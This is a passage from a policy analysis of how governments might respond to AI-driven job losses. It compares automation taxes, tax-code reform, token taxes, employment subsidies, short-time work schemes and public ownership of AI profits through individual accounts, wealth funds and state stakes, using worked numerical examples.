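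Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slowing technological progress itself. A tax raises revenue that the government can give back to people, while slower progress leaves the whole country with less. This is a good reason to prefer a modest tax to a ban on particular uses of AI, at least when jobs are the only concern.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) reach a similar tax by a different argument in *Inefficient Automation*. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they have found new work, but banks won't lend against those future wages, so the workers run short of money in the first years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The best tax in the model starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16.

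The tax brings modest gains. It raises the welfare of displaced workers by 0.80 percent but lowers that of other workers by 0.19 percent and that of new generations by 0.08 percent. Paying each displaced worker about $20,000 would help them as much, but Beraja and Zorzi prefer the tax because the payments would cost far more than Trade Adjustment Assistance ever did. A government willing to pay for good wage insurance would have less need for the tax.

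*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) recommends taxing robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still working, and ending the tax once they retire.

All three models fit a clerk in her fifties better than a graduate who can't find a first job. They assume newcomers can choose a safer occupation. In Beraja and Zorzi's results, the tax leaves new generations slightly worse off.

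The models also describe machines whose cost falls slowly. A 7 percent tax on the price of AI changes a firm's decision only if AI is less than about 6.5 percent cheaper than a person. If the full cost of having AI do a task fell by 5 percent a year, the tax would delay automation by about 16 months. If it fell 13-fold a year, as the price of reaching a given benchmark score has, the delay would be about ten days. Delaying automation by several years would take a much higher tax, which would also block some valuable uses.

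### Taxes that already favour machines

A government could stop subsidising automation before taxing it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the United States taxes work heavily and equipment lightly, so firms automate tasks that people could do just as cheaply.

Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, reports an estimate that labour has been taxed at an average of about 25 percent in recent decades, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell to 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the labour figure above 28.5 percent. One cause of the gap between labour and capital taxes is bonus depreciation, a rule that lets a business deduct much of the cost of equipment at once instead of over its years of use.

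Suppose the tax rates of 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on machines are simply added to cost. A person whose work costs $100 before tax then costs the firm $125. The firm would save money by choosing a machine that costs up to $119 before tax, since the tax brings that to just under $125. The country could therefore end up using a machine that costs 19 percent more than the person.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that modest tax reforms could raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent, or roughly 2 to 3 million jobs in the United States today. They think an additional automation tax would make the economy more efficient if Congress couldn't agree on the best mix of taxes. Their estimates come from machines and software that predate chatbots, so the figure for office work could be quite different.

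Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* disagrees, objecting that the argument about self-checkout machines ignores the other useful work cashiers could do. That is a fair point when other jobs are available. Taxing all investment more heavily is also risky, because new capital eventually raises wages after automation, as the worked example of the task model showed.

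Congress could also narrow the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on automation by cutting payroll tax. A cut of one percentage point on all wages would cost about $130 billion a year, almost as much as supporting 3 million displaced workers, and most of the money would go to workers whose jobs were never at risk and to their employers. Ending special write-offs for equipment and software would be cheaper and would work even if AI's gains stay small, because it would discourage only investments that depend on the tax break to be profitable. South Korea has reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, according to Beraja and Zorzi.

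### Taxing the people who gain

A government that only wants revenue can leave automation alone and tax the people who gain from it, but it needs to know who they are in the early years. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into those whom AI can replace, those who can help build AI, and everyone else, such as doctors and teachers. As AI improves, pay falls for the workers it can replace and rises faster than GDP for those who can help build it. Everyone else's pay grows at the same rate as GDP.

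If one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces. A tax on those profits therefore can't pay for full compensation, which also requires taxing the workers who are gaining. Later, the profits outgrow the losses and a profit tax is enough.

If AI's gains stay small, the economy may never reach that later stage. A finance ministry that plans to compensate clerks entirely from AI companies' profits could then lack the money for as long as the clerks need it. Taxing well-paid engineers more heavily is less popular but more dependable, because they are paid whether or not their employer makes a profit. The model makes this look easier than it is, because it assumes that people work just as much when taxes rise and that replaced workers move straight into other jobs.

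### What counts as an automated task

Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll records and firms' contracts for buying AI. This might work for a call centre that replaces 200 agents with one software contract. Estimating automation is much harder in an office where each of 200 people hands a tenth of their work to AI and the firm stops replacing those who leave.

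A new company can use AI from its first day and never replace anyone. If an automation tax applied only to jobs a company eliminated, an old insurer would pay it and a new competitor would not. The old insurer would lose customers to the competitor, and its clerks would lose their jobs anyway.

Lawmakers have therefore looked for something easier to count, such as tokens. AI companies already bill by the token, so a token tax would be cheap to collect. But it would fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and an insurer that uses it to replace its clerks. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers.

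A token tax also does little to slow automation where people check AI's work. In the earlier example, a report cost £100 when a person wrote it and £95 with AI, of which only £20 was for the AI. A 7 percent token tax would add £1.40, and the firm would still use AI. The tax would have to reach 25 percent to remove the £5 saving. After a 13-fold fall in the price of AI, it would have to exceed 1,500 percent.

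A fixed charge per token has the opposite problem. A charge equal to 2 percent of today's price would be 26 percent of the price after one such fall and 338 percent after two. Legislators would have to keep lowering it, or it would eventually block useful work.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first, but expect the effect to fade. AI software would become abundant and cheap, so its share of national income would shrink, while human work or computer hardware would stay scarce and take a larger share. They consider taxes on hardware more durable. Governments could also tax electricity, which utilities already meter, or land, which can't move abroad. But natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, which limits how much either tax could raise.

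### Moving work abroad and losing useful tools

If Britain taxed firms for automating claims handling, an insurer could send the claims to a subsidiary in a country without the tax, where AI would process them. Britain would lose the jobs, the tax revenue and the software business. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreement, or a border charge like those some governments plan for carbon-intensive imports. Such a charge would be harder to apply to claims decisions than to steel, because customs officers can weigh a shipment but can't see how a foreign office reached a decision.

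A tax on AI sales to domestic customers is harder to avoid because it applies wherever the supplier is based. It would let a country that imports AI collect revenue from foreign suppliers, whose profits it often can't tax. A 3 percent tax would raise $3 billion on each $100 billion of sales, enough to pay 60,000 displaced workers $50,000 each.

The largest risk is that a tax blocks tools that would have become valuable. An AI system that is 5 percent cheaper than a person this year may be 40 percent cheaper in three years, partly because firms have learned how to use it. Lehr and Restrepo leave this learning out of their model, and say their tax should be added to any subsidy needed to encourage it. If AI's gains are delayed, a high tax could postpone the income that would have paid to compensate displaced workers, whereas if the gains are small, there would be little to postpone. Since nobody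 yet knows which case applies, any tax should be low and should expire unless the legislature renews it.

The House jobs bill and Senator Wyden's tax on data centre operators would raise money, but neither charges a firm for replacing people, and they would have little effect on the claims handler's job. A 3 percent tax on AI costing £36,000 adds £1,080, so the insurer would still save £2,920 by replacing the handler.

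### Paying firms to keep people

Paying a firm to keep a worker has the same effect on its decision as charging it to replace one. If the insurer received a £5,000 tax credit for each claims handler, it would keep the handler rather than pay £36,000 for AI. The government would only need to count employees, not define an automated task.

The difficulty with the credit is its cost. Suppose the insurer has 100 handlers and would have replaced ten. A £5,000 credit for each handler costs £500,000, or £50,000 for each job saved, which is more than a handler's salary. The credit also has to rise as AI gets cheaper. During the pandemic, the US government lent firms about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the loans. David Autor and colleagues estimated that the program spent roughly $170,000 to $260,000 to preserve one job for a year. A credit for new technology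 could be better targeted, but firms would still claim it for people they had no plans to dismiss.

Short-time work is a cheaper option, in which an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme normally covers 60 percent of lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents, and supported about 6 million people at its peak in 2020. If an insurer cut the hours of 100 clerks earning £30,000 each by a fifth instead of dismissing 20 of them, each clerk would lose £6,000 and, at 60 percent, get £3,600 back. Ignoring tax, the public cost would be £360,000 a year, or £18,000 for each job saved.

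Short-time work subsidies suit delayed gains well because they could keep experienced staff in their jobs through the dip of the J-curve until growth came. If the gains stay small, that growth won't come. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme preserved jobs after the 2008 financial crisis while the payments lasted, but the benefit to workers faded afterwards. A limit of a year or two, with training during the unworked hours, would stop the scheme from supporting jobs that aren't coming back.

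Requiring employers to give notice of layoffs costs the government almost nothing. US federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. A worker who starts looking for a job two months before their pay stops may be without income for four months instead of six. For the analyst on $90,000, that would be worth $15,000, or 11 percent of the total loss, about as much as wage insurance on the 2005 terms. A longer notice period would help more but would make firms more cautious about hiring. Notice works equally well whether AI's gains are late, small or large, and it applies whatever caused the layoff. Since 2025, New York has also asked employers on its notice form whether automation played a part, which gives the state some data.

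None of these tools helps graduates who were never hired. To help them, a government would have to subsidise new posts. In the earlier example, AI raised the net cost of training an accountant from £5,000 to £35,000 a year. A £30,000 annual subsidy would restore the firm's old incentive to hire, but would cost £90,000 per trainee over three years. That is far more than the graduate would typically lose from a slow start, so it makes sense only in professions where the country will still need human experts. Smaller subsidies could work where trainees do more work that AI can't, such as visiting clients or inspecting damage.

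## Giving the public a share in AI profits

Taxes on automation or profits take money from owners after they have earned it. A government could instead make more people owners beforehand, so that they receive part of the profits directly. Economists call this predistribution.

The argument for giving the public a share in AI profits starts with how concentrated wealth already is. In the average OECD country, the richest tenth of households hold 52 percent of household wealth and the poorest 40 percent hold 3 percent, according to Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues. In the United States, the richest tenth hold nearly 80 percent. When AI moves income from wages to profits, most households lose pay and gain little from the higher profits. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that without a public share, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots".

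Growiec and colleagues add that a fixed cash benefit shrinks relative to a growing economy unless legislators keep raising it, and that capital owners would lobby against the increases. A public share of the country's capital grows as that capital grows, without a new vote.

Public ownership doesn't make compensation cheaper, though. In the earlier example, where AI was 5 percent cheaper than people, fully compensating workers took 95 percent of capital owners' gains. If those gains were spread evenly across the country's capital, the public would have to own 95 percent of it to fund that compensation. If AI were 40 percent cheaper, the public would have to own about two thirds.

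It also matters whether the government gets the shares free. If it buys them, the price will already reflect the success that investors expect. American share prices were historically high in August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A fund that bought AI shares at those prices would do unusually well only if AI did better than investors expected.

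| Form | Where the money comes from | Who owns the asset | When people can draw on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual capital accounts | Government, employers, savers, perhaps gifts of AI shares | The account holder | At a set age, or for purposes named in law |
| Public wealth fund | Taxes, borrowing, natural resources or company shares | The state, for all citizens | When the fund pays a regular dividend |
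| State stakes in companies | Companies hand over shares, or the state buys them | The state | When the government passes on the income |
| Workers' shares | Employers | The employee | Usually on selling the shares or leaving the firm |

### Accounts for individuals

Under its 2025 tax law, the United States already deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and the money goes into funds that track mostly American shares. The child generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18. If the shares earn 5 percent a year above inflation, the $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by then.

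Anthropic proposes making these accounts permanent and extending them first to young adults entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain, move house or gain a qualification, and the government could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies. Anthropic doesn't specify an amount. Depositing $1,000 for each of about 200 million working-age Americans would cost $200 billion, more than it would cost to support 3 million displaced workers for a year. After five years, each person would have about $1,280.

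Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs in the near term. It wants to start them while unemployment is still low because they need time to grow. To cover the $39,000 that a graduate might lose from a slow start to a career, the government would have to deposit about $13,300 at birth. That would cost roughly $48 billion a year for 3.6 million babies, most of whom might never need the money. It would also do nothing for people graduating now.

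Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues instead propose personal savings accounts as "rainy-day funds" for long spells of unemployment. Workers, employers and the state would contribute in whatever mix suits each country. Where people already have large savings, the government could let them withdraw about a third early once it had declared a serious and prolonged unemployment event. People who found work again might pay in more for a while to refill their accounts. The economists intend the accounts for moderate disruption, as a supplement to unemployment benefits.

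Suppose a clerk earning $45,000 and her employer together save 5 percent of her pay, $2,250 a year, at a 4 percent return. After ten years she has about $27,000 and could withdraw a third of it, $9,000, which is a little over two months' pay. If the government declared the event during a recession in which her investments had fallen by 35 percent, she could withdraw only about $5,900. Safer investments would avoid that loss, but she would give up most of her stake in an AI boom.

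Firms have so far responded to AI mostly by hiring fewer beginners, which might never lead a government to declare an emergency and release people's savings. A 22-year-old has no savings to release anyway. Compulsory saving can also hurt the poor, since the lowest-earning fifth of households already spend more than their income in most countries with data. The economists therefore suggest subsidising poorer savers instead of forcing them to save more.

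Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their share of public capital, because ownership would soon become concentrated again. Russia's experience in the 1990s supports this. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the industry. But the rule would also make the shares less useful in an emergency, because a displaced clerk could spend only the dividends.

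### What a public fund can pay

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The company calls its proposals "early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the fund would pay returns directly to citizens, but OpenAI left open how to finance it.

The first problem with any such fund is that it would have to be very large to pay everyone much. A $1 trillion fund earning 4 percent a year could pay out $40 billion annually, or about $120 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund's value halved, the payment would fall to about $60. Over the ten and a half years in the earlier example, the analyst who lost $135,000 would receive about $1,200. If the same $40 billion went only to 3 million displaced workers, each would get about $13,300 a year.

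Building the fund takes time as well. If the government paid in $50 billion a year and reinvested the 4 percent return, it would need 15 years to reach $1 trillion. With that $50 billion a year, the government could instead pay a million displaced workers $50,000 each annually, starting immediately.

The Berlin economist Giacomo Corneo has proposed a public fund that would buy shares around the world and pay the return to all citizens as an equal "social dividend". A government could build the fund faster by borrowing. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, credit Corneo with showing that such a fund can redistribute returns on capital without the economic harm of very high income taxes.

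A public fund that buys shares with borrowed money gains only if the shares earn more than the government pays in interest. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and the shares earned 7 percent, $30 billion a year would be left, or about $90 a person. If the shares then lost half their value, the government would owe $1 trillion against assets of $500 billion, probably just as its tax revenue was falling.

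### What Alaska and Norway show

Alaska has put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund since the late 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

In 2025 the Alaskan fund held more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident, and its dividend was $1,000 per person. A national fund of the same size per person would need about $37 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

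The dividend is small compared with the fund because the state now spends most of what it withdraws on public services. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to save money, and legislators have fought over its size ever since. It fell from $1,606 in 2019 to $992 in 2020, when the pandemic had put many Alaskans out of work. The size of a dividend like this depends on the state's budget and politics, not on how many people need help.

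Norway made its first deposit of oil money in 1996, and by the end of 2025 its fund was worth about $2 trillion, more than half of it from investment returns. The fund pays no dividends to individuals. The government spends about 3 percent of it through the budget in a normal year, and more in a crisis, as in 2020. For displaced workers this is a better model than Alaska's, because a budget can direct money to the people who have lost most.

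Norway also invests the fund entirely abroad, in thousands of companies, so that its savings don't depend on oil or on its own economy. An American fund made up of AI shares would instead tie the public's savings to the industry that was eliminating jobs.

Alongside the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, Texas and New Mexico have long-established funds that pay mainly for education, according to Fortune (2026). In the personal blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind these funds. Norway and Alaska own oil in the ground, and a state can collect a royalty on each barrel even from a company that makes no profit. A shareholder in an AI company, however, gets nothing until there are profits to share or a buyer for the shares.

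### Proposals to give the state company shares

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take half of the shares in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that, at current valuations, a 5 percent annual dividend would pay more than $1,000 to everyone in the country. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two, so that the public received a stake in the AI part.

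The law would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and Newsday reported that it would also cover any new company that reached the threshold. A start-up would lose half its shares when it crossed that line, so some founders would stay small or move abroad, and investors would pay less for young companies. A tax on only today's large AI companies would do less harm, because their founders and investors have already made most of the decisions it might have discouraged.

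President Trump has talked about voluntary stakes instead. According to Quartz, Altman first suggested to the administration in 2025 that AI companies could donate shares to a fund that pays citizens. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting a stake of 5 percent (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). No legal mechanism existed as of June (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), and the White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

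The federal government has taken stakes in other companies, but on a much smaller scale. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* puts the total commitment at $10 billion, most of it for the chipmaker Intel.

The table assumes that each stake pays 4 percent of its value a year to 340 million people. Sanders' estimate implies that the companies are together worth $14 trillion, so it probably overstates what a 5 percent gift from only the leading firms would bring in. The $3 trillion company is an example from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

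| Stake | Value | Yearly payment per person | If the shares halve | If they triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of one $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $7 | $4 | $21 |
| 5% of all the companies | $700 billion | $80 | $40 | $250 |
| The example fund | $1 trillion | $120 | $60 | $350 |
| 50% of all the companies | $7 trillion | $820 | $410 | $2,500 |

Only the Sanders bill would make a noticeable difference to most households, and it faces the greatest legal risk. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. Even if it survived, the companies might not have enough cash to pay the public. Paying a 5 percent dividend on the public's half of the shares would normally require paying the same on the other half, for a total of $700 billion a year. The fund could sell shares instead, but if their price didn't rise, selling 5 percent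 a year would shrink it by 40 percent within a decade.

Syed and colleagues suggest a narrower arrangement, in which firms that receive large public research grants, computing power or government contracts would hand over 1 to 5 percent of their equity in return. This would raise less money, but a company that agreed to the terms would find it harder to challenge them in court.

### Shares for workers

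Employers can also give shares to their staff. Anthropic lists partial worker ownership of AI companies as an idea worth studying in case unemployment becomes very high. Shares in an employer help protect a worker against automation, because the worker receives part of whatever the firm saves.

The hedge fails when AI saves little. In the earlier example, the insurer saved £4,000 a year by replacing a claims handler with AI, and the handler lost £10,000. Even if the handler received the whole saving, it would cover only 40 percent of the loss. If AI had cost £20,000, half of the saving would have covered the loss.

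Giving workers shares in their employer also concentrates their risk, because a company in trouble may lay people off just as its share price collapses. People the company never hired get no shares, and neither do those who work for governments or charities.

### When AI shares pay and when people need help

The main difficulty with all these proposals is that AI shares pay most when AI succeeds. In a boom, everyone would receive a growing dividend, but the country could then also afford other help. If workers lose their jobs and the gains stay small, the dividend shrinks just when they most need it.

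Sanders' office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the $1,000 would lose part of it.

The fund's shares might help displaced workers before AI profits arrive, because investors pay now for profits they expect later. The fund could sell some shares while prices were high and use the money to support those workers. If investors lost patience before the fund sold, it would have to sell in a crash, when lenders and pension savers were also losing money.

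A public stake in AI companies could pay out something even when AI adds little to the economy, because AI suppliers still make sales when their product is only slightly cheaper than a worker. If enough of that revenue were profit, AI shares could do well while the economy barely grew. But much of it goes to chipmakers, electricity companies and builders, and today's share prices already reflect expectations of very large profits.

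Holding shares in the whole market would reduce the risk less than one might expect, though it would also give the fund part of the savings at firms that use AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that a few technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500. If their share prices halved and all others held steady, a $1 trillion fund tracking the index would lose at least a fifth of its value, and the $120 payment would fall to about $95. A recession would probably pull down the other shares too. A fund that also held foreign shares, bonds and property would be safer, though it would earn less in a boom.

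A tax on existing wealth depends even less on AI. American households own roughly $180 trillion, and Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues put the richest tenth's share at nearly 80 percent. An annual tax of about 0.1 percent on their wealth would raise the $150 billion needed to support 3 million displaced workers, without waiting for a fund to grow. But private companies are hard to value, rich people can move, and opponents would challenge a federal wealth tax in court. Twelve OECD countries taxed net wealth in 1990, but only four still did in 2017.

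If AI's gains might stay small, a government should fund support for displaced workers from taxes and treat AI shares as a source of extra income in a boom.

### Who would control the shares

Under the Sanders bill, the president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the public's votes to block company decisions that hurt Americans. A commission with half of the votes could slow automation directly, without having to define which tasks count as automated, as a tax would require. Slowing automation would also reduce the profits that pay the public's dividend.

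Public ownership could also make other policies harder. Axios notes that a government with a stake has a financial incentive to help AI companies grow. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by a tenth, everyone's $1,000 payment would fall by about $100, so voters might oppose the rule. Half the revenue from a profits tax would come from the public's own fund. Non-voting shares would prevent political interference in the companies but leave these incentives in place.

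The American Action Forum argues that a government shareholder would protect established companies and weaken competition. A new company with a cheaper model would lower the value of the public's shares, so officials might be slow to give it contracts or licences. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies might want the state as an owner as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A company that offers 5 percent of its shares may expect a rescue in return, which could cost taxpayers more than the shares ever paid them.

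Norway limits these conflicts by never holding more than 10 percent of any company. A fund that held small stakes in thousands of companies would have little reason to favour one of them. It would also have little power over how any of them used AI, so a government would still need laws to steer the technology.

### Countries without large AI companies

An American dividend would not help a call-centre worker in Manila, even one replaced by an American company's AI. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman (2025) that could help workers in other countries. Large firms would transfer some of their shares to a country's public fund. Each firm's contribution would depend on its sales in that country, so moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce what it owed.

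A small market would receive a modest amount. Suppose AI companies worth $14 trillion gave up 5 percent of their shares, divided among countries in proportion to the companies' sales in each. A country with 1 percent of the sales would get $7 billion in shares, which would pay $280 million a year at a 4 percent annual return. That is about a tenth of the $3.1 billion a year that the Philippine government would lose if a quarter of the country's outsourcing industry disappeared. The companies could also threaten to leave a small market that acted alone.

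A government can buy foreign shares without anyone's permission, which is how Norway came to own part of most large technology companies. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues think personal savings accounts would help most in countries where both savings and social protection are low, such as Slovakia, Lithuania, Estonia, South Korea and Australia. If those accounts held shares from around the world, their owners would gain from AI companies based abroad.

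Investing in domestic AI firms is a riskier way to give the public a stake. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support its own start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. The fund amounts to about £7 per resident and is meant to serve industrial policy, not to pay households.

Poorer countries have the most to gain from owning foreign shares but are least able to afford them. The Philippines would need a fund of about $78 billion, roughly 16 percent of its annual output, to earn $3.1 billion a year at a 4 percent return. It would have to raise that money through taxes or borrowing before the call centres began to close.
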